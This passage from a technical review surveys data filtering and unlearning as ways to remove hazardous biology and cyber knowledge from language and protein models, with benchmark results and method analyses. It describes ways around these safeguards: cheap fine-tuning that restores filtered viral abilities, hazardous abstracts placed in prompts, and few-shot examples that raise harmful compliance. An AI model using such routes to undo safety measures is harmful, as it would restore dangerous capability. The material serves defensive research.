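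Token filtering still slightly lowered scores on harmless biology but did not affect scores on other sciences or the humanities. The classifier makes mistakes, so part of this remaining loss may be avoidable too. These results don't show how much of it would remain with perfect labels.

Removing individual tokens from the training data also doesn't separate a token's good uses from its bad ones. Rathi and Radford removed all of medicine, including what patients would want to know. Their filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model could, but they were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. When the researchers trained the models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary questions more often. Rathi and Radford think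 it learned to recognise unfamiliar material. This helps with blocking a whole subject, but if all of medicine is equally unfamiliar to a model, it has little basis for answering a patient's question while refusing one from someone planning a poisoning.

### Protein models without viruses

Some of the clearest evidence that a domain can be removed without harming a model's other abilities comes from work on proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in missing letters in these strings, and in the process learns a good deal about how proteins work. Developers usually release these models for anyone to download, and some have left viral sequences out of the training data as a precaution.

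Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this precaution in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study led partly by AISI. They trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the architecture of ESM-2, a widely used model family. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, which made up 4.8% of the database. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

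They measured three abilities:

- Filling in missing amino acids. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161, which means that the probability of the correct amino acid fell by about 15% on average. On other proteins, the loss changed by less than 0.01 at every size.
- Predicting the effects of mutations. Maiwald and colleagues compared the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins it rose by about 0.23 either way.
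- Predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch. At 3 billion parameters, precision fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose by 0.6 points on others.

So what these models learn from viruses helps them very little with other proteins. Training on some viruses also helps surprisingly little with others. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, a 650-million-parameter model lost ability mostly on those families.

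The damage to viral abilities was uneven, though. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three-quarters of the lost ability to fill in amino acids. Predictions for mutations in the influenza family barely changed. ESM-2 models are rather poor at viral proteins to begin with, so they had little ability to lose on many families.

As with GRAM's virology module, removing the whole domain doesn't separate its good uses from its bad ones. Someone designing a vaccine may want to know which mutations a viral protein tolerates, and so may someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. The filter makes the model worse for both. Maiwald and colleagues point out that their tests measure ability with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. A developer could still reasonably accept the loss, since a model for designing enzymes may never need knowledge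 of viruses.

Another experiment shows why it is hard to keep an ability out completely. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. The model had never trained on viral proteins, so it improved by getting better at predicting mutations in general, not by recovering hidden viral knowledge. An unfiltered model given the same extra training also improved and stayed ahead, so the viral data still mattered.

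Evo 2 is an open DNA model whose developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, reports joint work on Evo 2 with Princeton University and others, and warns that harmful knowledge "may persist" in the model's hidden layers. If the filter worked, any such knowledge must come from the sequences that remained, so a better filter for the same viruses wouldn't remove it.

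### Relearning from text and from proteins

The text and protein experiments seem to disagree about how well filtering withstands later fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and report that the filtered models resisted relearning throughout. They lasted more than ten times as long as unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles the activations on harmful text. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned on the removed viral sequences and found that performance recovered almost completely at every model size. The most expensive recovery, filling in amino acids with the 3-billion-parameter model, cost at most about 80 dollars in rented computing.

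Attacking the text models and recovering the protein models took similar amounts of computing. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives about 13 billion billion operations for the longest attack on the text models. Full recovery of the largest protein model took between 14 and 24 billion billion. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone could also undo the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for under 100 dollars. They treat 10,000 steps as enough for recovery, while O'Brien and colleagues say their models withstood that many. But O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands.

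The attackers' data may explain more of the difference. The attacker in the protein experiment had the removed sequences, most of which are in public databases. The attacker in the text experiment had 24,453 papers, whereas the filter had removed about 35 million web documents, many of them harmless. Removed text isn't always better for an attacker, though. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on 80,000 removed documents that their classifier rated as most hazardous, the model recovered less knowledge than it did from the same amount of text from the papers. They expect that gap to close for an attacker with everything the filter removed. They also think good data is a likely bottleneck, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over 200,000 dollars to make. The 80-dollar figure from Maiwald and colleagues excludes the cost of finding data.

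The tests may also explain part of the gap. Fine-tuning on viral proteins gives a model direct practice at filling them in. A text model that reads papers gets less direct practice at answering questions about them, so it may need more training to improve as much. Nobody has run the two experiments with matching data and tests, so how much each difference matters is unknown.

Model size has a mixed effect. Larger protein models learned faster per step, but filtering had left them further behind, so they needed more tokens to catch up. Rathi and Radford found that larger text models needed fewer tokens as a share of their original training. But their larger models had also trained on more text, whereas the protein models had all trained on the same amount.

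The speed at which a filtered model relearns is a useful standard for judging unlearning. The protein models quickly gained an ability that was never in their weights, so recovery in an unlearned model suggests leftover knowledge only if it is much faster than in a filtered one. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text, the model whose training data had been filtered by document needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as the one treated with RMU, and the model whose data had been filtered by token needed 13 times as many. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text distinguishes filtering from unlearning more clearly. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, it quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' harmful knowledge.

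### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A user can also give the model the missing knowledge without changing its weights. Models can use new facts from a prompt, which is why they can summarise a report written after their training ended. A hazardous paper in the prompt can therefore replace the one the developer removed, and a model with a search tool may find the paper on its own. O'Brien and colleagues cite *Ununlearning*, a 2024 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, for the point that a language model doesn't need to know harmful information to provide it. According to the paper's full title, unlearning "is not sufficient for content regulation", and the same reasoning applies to filtering.

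O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a hazardous paper and designed to be hard for non-experts without the abstract but easy with it. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a scientific abstract, which hardly any developer would want to remove. This weakness doesn't depend on how a network stores knowledge, so a network without superposition would share it.

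Adding circuit breaking to filtered models helped, because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text whatever its source. These models often failed to answer even when given the abstract. Circuit breaking would presumably disrupt the same abstract for a researcher working on a vaccine. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

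Protein models may have a similar weakness. Maiwald and colleagues studied only models that work from their weights. They expect filtering to be less effective in models that look up related sequences while making a prediction.

Prompts can supply behaviour as well as facts. O'Brien and colleagues examined two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of which was trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. The filtered model never complied with plain harmful requests. But when the prompt included examples of compliance, it scored 0.85 on a scale of harmful compliance, against 0.67 for the unfiltered model. A few examples can show a model how to comply, though they can't teach it a subject like virology. The researchers suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, and poorly for a general willingness to help with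 harm.

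## Benchmarks in which harmful and harmless material overlap

The harmless subjects closest to the target of unlearning are the hardest to score fairly, as O'Brien and colleagues found with virology. A benchmark can make an imprecise method look precise if it tests only harmless subjects further from the target. Several newer benchmarks try to prevent this by putting harmful and harmless material side by side.

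### WMDP and its nearest neighbours

WMDP, published in 2024, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues didn't want to publish a guide to building weapons, so they asked about proxies, meaning knowledge that leads up to a hazard, lies close to it or forms one component of it. Research on making existing viruses more dangerous, for example, stands in for the creation of new ones. They also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Zephyr scored about the same on these as on the published ones, both before and after RMU, so the proxies seem to work. But the proxies also border on ordinary science, so a model that forgets everything in WMDP also loses knowledge that isn't itself hazardous.

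RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, lowered three models' accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions almost to the level of guessing. Their average on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell by only one or two points. The three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr removed less hazardous knowledge and lowered the MMLU average by 7 to 17 points. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25% on every test.

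| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (WMDP) | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
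| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

On Zephyr, RMU removed 84% of the margin above guessing in hazardous biology and 97% in ordinary virology, which it was supposed to spare. Yi also lost a larger share of its margin in virology than in hazardous biology, but Mixtral did not. College biology, which is less closely related to the hazardous material, lost at most five points.

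Li and colleagues consider most cybersecurity knowledge useful for both attack and defence. They think biology has more knowledge that is mainly offensive, such as the history of weapons programmes, and so expect it to be better suited to unlearning. Yet computer security suffered less than virology in all three models, losing between 40 and 64% of its margin above guessing. We might expect the opposite if dual-use overlap determined the damage. The result is only weak evidence against the dual-use explanation, because the MMLU security questions may be less similar to the hazardous questions than the virology ones are. It does suggest that experts' judgements of which field is more dual-use poorly predict what RMU will damage.

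The same pattern appears with harmless subjects. Li and colleagues also used RMU to remove law, economics and physics from Zephyr in three separate runs, and tested a related subject each time. Removing international and professional law cut the jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics lowered the econometrics score only from 45.6% to 41.2%. Removing physics lowered the mathematics score from 34.6% to 29.2%. Li and colleagues describe this as a small variation, but Zephyr was so weak at mathematics that the drop was more than half of its margin above guessing.

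### A small drop in a broad average

MMLU averages scores over 57 subjects, so a large loss in one barely changes the overall score. Zephyr's MMLU score fell by one point. If every subject counted equally, its losses in virology and computer security would together account for 0.8 points of that drop, so most of it could have come from the two subjects that mattered most.

Recent results are better, but they are often measured the same way. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) introduced PINT, which makes a model's internal representation of a passage as uninformative as possible about the next token. PINT reduced the accuracy of Llama-3-70B, a model ten times the size of Zephyr, from 53.0% to 27.6% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and from 75.2% to 75.0% on MMLU.

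Again assuming equal weights, an 11-point loss in computer security alone would produce the 0.2-point drop in the average. Computer security could have lost more if other subjects improved slightly, or nothing, since the result varied by about 0.2 points between runs. The experiment is good evidence that a large model can lose the hazardous knowledge a test measures and remain generally competent. A security professional who wanted to use the model would need a separate score for computer security.

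### Harmful and harmless questions in one prompt

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual benchmarks make unlearning look more effective than it is because their forget and retain questions are so different. Their example is someone asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is botulinum toxin, which is both a medicine and a potential weapon, so it isn't clear which set the question belongs to.

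Their benchmark, BLUR, mostly uses a simpler test that joins a question from the forget set of an existing benchmark to a harmless question on an unrelated subject. In one prompt, a question about a cloned piece of norovirus is followed by one about Euler's theorem in number theory. Hu and colleagues wrote such prompts for WMDP, TOFU, a Harry Potter benchmark and RWKU, which covers 200 famous people. They measured how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question reappeared, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer.

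They tested five methods: gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, each with and without a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions, and SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to diverge from the original's predictions on the forget set and match them elsewhere. On WMDP, Harry Potter and RWKU, adding the forget question at least halved the score on the harmless question for every method. With gradient ascent on WMDP, the score fell from 0.23 to 0.06. In the norovirus example, the unlearned model still gave a recognisable version of Euler's theorem when asked only about that, but its output left the theorem out entirely when it was asked both questions together.

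Dual-use overlap can't explain this, because number theory doesn't help anyone make norovirus. The model had also retained the theorem. But these scores probably overstate the problem. Even an undamaged model may answer each question more briefly when a prompt contains two, and the main results don't include the original model's score on the joint prompts. Some of the unlearned models were also already badly damaged. After gradient ascent on WMDP, their answers to harmless questions had a perplexity of 108, compared with 1.4 for the original model. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a reference model, here the original one, and a value of 108 suggests near-gibberish.

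A second test in BLUR avoids the difficulty with two-part answers. Hu and colleagues took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with a term that is common in the forget set. A question on abstract algebra, for instance, might include the name of a viral enzyme as an option. The correct answer stays the same, and the new option should be easy to dismiss. Scores for gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation and SCRUB changed by less than two points, and some rose, perhaps because these methods had made the inserted terms less likely as answers. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%.

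This result also makes RMU's virology scores harder to interpret. If a single hazardous term among the options can make a model fail at algebra, a virology question full of such terms could make it fail even if it still knows the subject. Some of the apparent collateral loss of knowledge may therefore be a reaction to vocabulary. A student gets nonsense either way, but the distinction matters for the diagnosis. If the network still holds the knowledge, the overlap between harmful and harmless facts is not what caused the failure, and a more selective method could leave that knowledge usable.

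BLUR also includes texts for relearning, graded by how close they are to the forget set. None contains the answers. For WMDP, the texts range from related biology, the closest, through general college biology to Lorem Ipsum, a placeholder text in mock Latin. After gradient ascent, answers to the forget questions shared 0.12 of their content with the original model's answers. Fine-tuning on the closest texts raised this to 0.31, on college biology to 0.17, and on Lorem Ipsum to 0.15.

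Mock Latin contains no microbiology, so the gain from it shows that the model still had something to recover, though not necessarily hazardous knowledge. The score counts every shared word, so a model that had been producing gibberish would improve just by writing normal sentences again. The much larger gain from related texts is harder to attribute to restored fluency, but it fits both explanations. Similar texts may restore the shared parts of the network, or they may supply facts from which the model can infer the missing ones.

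### Documents that share some of their facts

BLUR joins separate questions, whereas real documents mix the two kinds of material throughout. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the *DUSK* benchmark around this problem. They used GPT-4 to invent 120 professors, with 20 facts about each, and wrote five documents in different styles, such as an interview and a feature story. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and the other 60 appear in one each, 12 per document. The forget set is one document and the retain set is the other four.

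A perfect method would remove the 12 professors unique to the forget document and keep everyone else. Unusually, we know what a perfect result looks like, because Jeung and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on the four retained documents. They tested nine configurations of five basic methods on Llama-3-8B. The table shows the basic methods without added training on the retain set, except for RMU, which always includes some. The first three columns show how closely the model's answers match the correct ones, from 0 to 100, and the last averages six general tests. The task vector method fine-tunes a model on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. TAU applies gradient ascent to the best-memorised passages first.

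| Model | Facts only in the forget document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in retained documents | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained without the forget document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
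| Task vectors | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 35.8 |

No method came near the retrained model. Most methods stopped models from reproducing the forget document's exact wording, but the models could still answer questions about the facts in it. Adding training on the retained documents didn't reliably help. With this training, models that used gradient ascent kept more of the shared facts but forgot less, while those that used negative preference optimisation forgot more but lost more of the shared facts.

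The size of the damage partly reflects the study's design. To compare methods at a similar level of damage, Jeung and colleagues stopped each run after the first pass through the data in which the score on retained-only facts fell below 70. This guaranteed that every method would lose at least 18 points on those facts. But the rule didn't determine how far below 70 the score fell, and a single pass of gradient ascent took it from at least 70 to 52.5. The rule also didn't determine the loss of shared facts, which was larger in relative terms for almost every method.

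Shared facts have an extra disadvantage because the developer's instructions conflict. The forget document contains profiles of 72 professors to be forgotten, but the model is supposed to remember 60 of them. This conflict can't explain the damage to the retained-only professors, who never appear in the forget document.

The facts themselves did not make either loss unavoidable, because the retrained model, which has the same architecture, learned almost all the shared facts and almost none of the unique ones. This is unsurprising, since one invented professor's office number can't be inferred from another's. Jeung and colleagues attribute some of the damage to entangled representations, because negative preference optimisation disturbed the model's behaviour on the retained documents before unlearning was complete. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the model's outputs and did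 not vary how the network represented the professors.

### When a surviving fact counts as a failure

DUSK's standard is that a model should keep any fact that also appears in the retained documents. Jeung and colleagues give the example of a newspaper report of an earthquake that Wikipedia also describes. If the newspaper demands the removal of its article, the model should lose the article's wording and anything that only the newspaper reported, but it may keep the fact that the earthquake happened. A model retrained without the article would also contain that fact.

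The retraining standard is reasonable for copyright but can be disastrous for safety. Suppose the forget set contains a paper on how to make a toxin, and an old patent in the retain set gives the same method. A model retrained without the paper would still learn the method from the patent. An unlearned model that keeps the method therefore meets the retraining standard, but it fails on safety because it can still help someone make the toxin, regardless of where it learned how.

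If K_f is the set of facts in the forget set, K_r the set of facts in the retain set, and H the set of hazardous facts, the two standards ask for the removal of different things:

retraining standard: K_f ∖ K_r
safety standard: H, wherever it occurs

Methods can rank differently depending on whether a benchmark treats shared facts as knowledge to keep or to remove. TAU scored lowest on keeping DUSK's shared facts, at 33.5, but would have ranked first if those facts had been hazardous and the goal had been to remove them.

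The overlap can be large. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined MUSE, a widely used benchmark for removing news articles and Harry Potter books from AI models. They used software to break each text into simple facts that relate two things, such as "Harry Potter attends Hogwarts". About a third of the facts in the forget sets also occurred in the retain sets (31.7% for news and 33.7% for books).

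Counting those shared facts made unlearning look less successful than it was. The average overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones was 26.1% with the shared facts included and 19.7% without them. Exact matching is a rough way to find duplicates, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, because the same words can mean different things in different contexts. It can also miss a fact that two texts express differently. A developer concerned about safety could still use such a list for the opposite purpose, to identify what else to remove from the retain set.

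The two standards also differ on inference. The retraining standard permits a model to work out facts that follow from what it kept. The deep-unlearning experiments of Wu and colleagues were stricter than exact unlearning because they required that the target no longer follow from the remaining facts.

Even the target score depends on the standard. Shkabrii and colleagues aim to match a retrained model when they remove news articles or facts about invented authors, but aim for random guessing when they remove hazardous knowledge. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data still score above chance on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, so a model pushed down to chance level, 25%, may well have lost knowledge that exact unlearning would have kept.

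### Why similarity doesn't identify the cause

Across these benchmarks, unlearning mostly does more damage to knowledge that is more similar to the forget set. RMU lowered scores much more in virology than in college biology. In DUSK, the nine configurations scored 1 to 12% lower than the retrained model on general tests, 18 to 40% lower on professors who appear only in the retained data, and 25 to 66% lower on professors who appear in both the retained and forget data.

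Kale and Harris's ConceptGuard brings the two kinds of material even closer together by pairing harmful and harmless answers about the same concepts. Gradient ascent with a retain set erased both halves almost completely. This could mean that no method can separate the two halves, or only that this one is too blunt to do so.

This pattern fits both explanations, because similar texts tend to share both facts and activations. The same is true of the three divisions of examples in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*.

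Shkabrii and colleagues built a small test that comes closer to separating them. They taught a one-billion-parameter Llama model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, with eight possibilities for each. The model then had to forget the occupations of 256 people and keep their majors. The forget and retain questions are about as similar as they could be, since they concern the same people and differ only in whether they are about occupation or major.

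Both RMU and PINT brought accuracy on the occupations close to guessing, which is 12.5% here. RMU also cut accuracy on the majors from 99% to 19%, while PINT kept it at 97%. No choice of layer or settings for RMU closed this gap. The model and the data were the same, so RMU's damage was avoidable despite the extreme similarity. Knowing the majors also did not reveal the occupations, because after PINT the model knew nearly all the majors but could do little better than guess the occupations.

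That independence makes the result clear but limits how far it applies to weapons knowledge. Knowing a person's major barely helps predict their job in this data, whereas knowing general virology may help someone a good deal in working out how to make a virus more dangerous. DUSK has the same limitation. WMDP uses real science, but it doesn't include a retrained model for measuring how much virology could have survived.

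A more informative benchmark would use real hazards and two sets of harmless questions, equally close to the hazardous text in the model's activations. One set would cover facts that the harmful task depends on, such as how a virus enters a cell. The other would cover facts that merely occur in the same papers, such as who discovered the virus and when. If the best available methods could preserve performance on the second set but always reduced it on the first, dual-use overlap would be the more likely explanation. If they reduced performance equally on both, the more likely explanation would be the network or the method. Experts would have to sort the questions, which would be difficult because they would need to decide in advance which facts a harmful task requires.

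## Unlearning methods that avoid shared directions

Most developers start with a finished network and can't afford to train a better organised one, but they can choose what an update changes. Several recent methods find the directions in activation space that represent harmless knowledge, and then change the network only outside them. If unlearning damages harmless knowledge only because updates also change the network along those directions, such a method should remove harmful knowledge with little other damage. But if the harmful knowledge mostly consists of things that harmless tasks also need, the method must either leave it in place or damage those tasks.

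### Entities that share directions

These methods are worth using only if removing one item damages others through shared directions. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) with entities such as places, medical terms and social groups. They mainly worry that someone could misuse removal requests to damage knowledge that nobody asked to remove, but the same damage could happen by accident.

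The researchers compared the activations that different entities produce, after correcting for directions that nearly all entities share. They then used gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation to make two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, unlearn one group of entities. Another model scored the two models' answers about entities outside the unlearning request from 0 to 1. The table gives the average fall in score.

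| Entities in the removal request | Fall for the tested entities | Fall for unrelated entities |
|---|---|---|
| Entities that overlap with the tested ones | 0.331 | 0.082 |
| The same number of random entities | 0.052 | 0.027 |

One damaged model described Australia as a science fiction film and a child as a web framework. Gentler unlearning didn't help much, because the intended and unintended losses grew together. In a test on social groups, eight passes of gradient ascent lowered the score by 0.800 for the entities targeted for unlearning and by 0.855 for the others.

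This looks like interference between unrelated items, but the random requests matched the others only in size, not in how thoroughly the model forgot them, and less thorough forgetting probably causes less damage elsewhere. The overlapping entities had very different names, but their similarity in meaning averaged 0.657 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to interpret without a figure for random pairs. The overlap also depended on context. In a sample of 30 pairs, the similarity was almost perfect when the names were the only input, but 0.26 when the names appeared in questions, compared with 0.13 for control pairs. Some of the overlap may therefore come from how the network processes an isolated name rather than from the knowledge it stores about the entity.

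Li, Zhu and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by retraining the models on the damaged entities and pushing the activations of the requested entities away from those of the damaged entities. On Llama, the average score of the damaged entities rose from 0.42 to 0.78, close to the original 0.84. The score of the requested entities also rose, from 0.40 to 0.56, but stayed well below the original 0.81. The two groups can therefore be at least partly separated within the same network, which suggests that much of the overlap comes from how the network stores them.

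### A projector for harmless activations

Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (OBU) tries to prevent such damage instead of repairing it. Niccolò Ronchetti describes the method in a single-author preprint, *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*.

A layer of this kind multiplies each incoming activation h by a matrix of weights W. OBU first runs harmless prompts through the model, collects the activations h₁ to h_N at every token, and computes their second-moment matrix:

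K = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ

This matrix records how far the activations extend in each direction. Its eigenvectors are a set of orthogonal directions, which OBU ranks by how much of the activations' average squared length lies along each. It keeps the leading directions that together account for 95% of the total and makes them the columns of a matrix V. The projector

P = I − VVᵀ

then removes whatever part of an activation lies in the protected subspace, the space that these directions span. OBU replaces any proposed update ΔW with ΔW·P.

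The proof that this protects harmless activations is short. An activation inside the protected subspace can be written as h = Vc for some list of numbers c. Because the columns of V are orthogonal unit vectors, VᵀV = I, so

Ph = Vc − V(VᵀV)c = Vc − Vc = 0
(W + ΔW·P)h = Wh

The layer therefore gives exactly the same output as before, however large the update is.

On the harmless prompts, up to 5% of the activations' average squared length lies outside the subspace, and the update can change the layer's response to that part. That part may matter despite its small size, because squared length doesn't measure importance. The total includes the average activation, which all the prompts share, while the details that distinguish one vaccine from another may contribute very little. In one middle layer of Google's Gemma-3-4B, five of 2,560 directions accounted for 90% of the total, but reaching 99%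 took 688.

### How much room is left

Protecting more directions leaves fewer for unlearning. Ronchetti measured this tradeoff in four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In the last quarter of their layers, at the point where attention sends its output to the rest of the network, protecting 95% of the harmless total took only 8% of the dimensions on average. He concludes that this leaves plenty of dimensions for unlearning.

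The 8% figure comes from 100 prompts, and the protected share grows with the number of prompts. In a related measurement elsewhere in the same networks, the share rose from 4% with 10 prompts to 27% with 500. The unlearning runs used 2,076 prompts, so they probably protected more than 8%.

The harmful knowledge also may not lie in the free dimensions. In the earlier vector example, an update that avoided s and w could change u but not the shared component s. The method also protects only the directions that the prompts use. If a harmless subject doesn't appear in the prompts and its features point in random directions, an average of 92% of their squared length lies outside a protected subspace with 8% of the dimensions, and the update can change that part.

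### Refusing more and forgetting little

Ronchetti tested two versions of OBU. Projected LoRA trains a small adapter by gradient ascent on hazardous cybersecurity text, but the adapter receives Ph instead of h. Closed-form surgery, which needs no training, finds the main directions of hazardous text and subtracts the layer's response to them, except where this would affect the protected subspace.

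The table gives percentages before and after unlearning. The first results column shows the share of 519 harmful questions from ConceptGuard that the model answered rather than refused.

| Model and version | Harmful questions answered | WMDP-Cyber accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, projected LoRA | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, surgery | 22.5 → 22.2 | 49.3 → 48.2 | 73.9 → 73.2 |
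| Gemma-3-4B, projected LoRA | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, surgery | 30.6 → 40.8 | 41.1 → 39.1 | 57.1 → 54.6 |
| Granite-4.2-3B, projected LoRA | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B, surgery | 78.0 → 73.2 | 38.4 → 31.5 | 52.4 → 41.1 |

The fall from 22.5% to 3.9% on Qwen is impressive, especially as the model still answered all the matching harmless questions. But the same edit barely changed Qwen's score on hazardous cybersecurity. Ronchetti concludes that the edit mainly makes the model refuse rather than erasing facts. Results on a fourth model, SmolLM3-3B, support this. It hardly ever refused harmful questions before unlearning, and it still answered 99.6% of them after projected LoRA. Gradient ascent apparently makes technical answers less likely, which leads a model that already tends to refuse to do so more often.

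The test on harmless questions counts any answer as a success, right or wrong, so it doesn't measure whether the model kept its harmless knowledge. After projected LoRA, Granite still answered 99.8% of these questions, but it lost about three-quarters of its margin above guessing on both WMDP-Cyber and MMLU, so the projector didn't prevent a general loss of ability.

WMDP-Cyber accuracy on Gemma fell only slightly, from 41.1% to 39.1%. This may be because hazardous and ordinary cybersecurity knowledge depend on the same components, so that protecting the ordinary knowledge also protects the hazardous knowledge, or because the method is too weak. A control experiment on Qwen favours the second explanation, at least for that model. Ronchetti trained the same adapter without the projector, so that it could change shared directions freely. If protecting those directions had been the main obstacle,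 accuracy should have fallen much further, but it fell only to 47.3%. Both versions change only the attention outputs in the last quarter of the layers, while researchers generally think that models store facts mainly in the MLP blocks. The adapter may therefore have been unable to remove the facts, whether or not they shared directions with other knowledge.

The control also kept answering every harmless question, so this experiment doesn't show that the projector was necessary. The preprint doesn't compare OBU with established methods such as RMU either.

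### Directions common to harmful texts

OBU needs harmless prompts to decide what to protect. With Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), Sondej and Yang instead look for shared directions within the harmful texts themselves. They reason that anything present in most of these texts, such as English grammar or the general concept of a virus, is probably not what makes a particular fact dangerous.

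The update to a layer's weights is a sum over tokens:

ΔW = Σₜ gₜaₜᵀ

Here aₜ is the activation entering the layer at token t, and gₜ is the gradient at the layer's output, which shows how the output should change. If aₜ consists mostly of the general concept of a capital, the update will also change how the layer responds to other capitals. CIR therefore removes the average and the most common directions (24 for activations, 36 for gradients) from both vectors before multiplying them.

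Even facts with little in common can have overlapping updates. Sondej and Yang found a 10% overlap between the update for Paris and the update for the fact that salt contains sodium, compared with 84% between Paris and Madrid. They warn that such small overlaps could accumulate when a developer removes many facts, although some would probably cancel. Overlaps for translations of the Paris fact varied widely, from 54% in German to 4% in Portuguese. The updates for two sentences with the same meaning can therefore overlap less than the updates for two different facts in the same wording, so overlap is a poor guide to whether knowledge is dual-use.

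Sondej and Yang first stopped each run when loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under that limit, the older methods reduced accuracy on hazardous questions by at most one percentage point. The researchers then allowed the older methods a 3% rise but kept CIR at 0.1%. After a fine-tuning attack, CIR's reduction in hazardous-biology accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B was still 80 times that of the best older method, partly because the older methods' remaining reductions were close to zero.

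### RepSelect

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, developed CIR further. RepSelect weakens the common directions instead of deleting them. It finds the 512 strongest directions in the update for the harmful texts, vᵢ, each with a strength λᵢ, and changes each activation to

a′ = a − Σᵢ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ)(a·vᵢ)vᵢ

where λ_min is the strength of the weakest of the 512. A direction 20 times as strong as the weakest keeps one-twentieth of its original size, and the weakest stays the same. RepSelect treats the gradients in the same way.

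In one layer of Llama, the 50 directions along which harmful biology texts varied most also accounted for 36.4% of the variation in harmless biology texts. Words associated with these directions included "virus", "RNA" and "the". Weaker directions responded to niche details, such as particular strains and laboratory techniques.

In Sondej and colleagues' measurements, harmful texts varied about four times as much as harmless ones along the strongest directions, but only 1.3 to 1.4 times as much along the weakest. By that comparison, the strongest directions are more specific to harmful texts, which fits poorly with the paper's description of the weaker directions as the specific ones. A simpler explanation for why changing the weak directions does less damage is that harmless texts depend less on them, whether or not those directions are specific to anything harmful.

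A later variant of RepSelect follows this reasoning more closely. It measures the common directions on harmless text and weakens each by the square of its strength. That square roughly matches how much harmless text varies along the direction. This variant was the best version, or close to it, in all 15 combinations of three models and five datasets.

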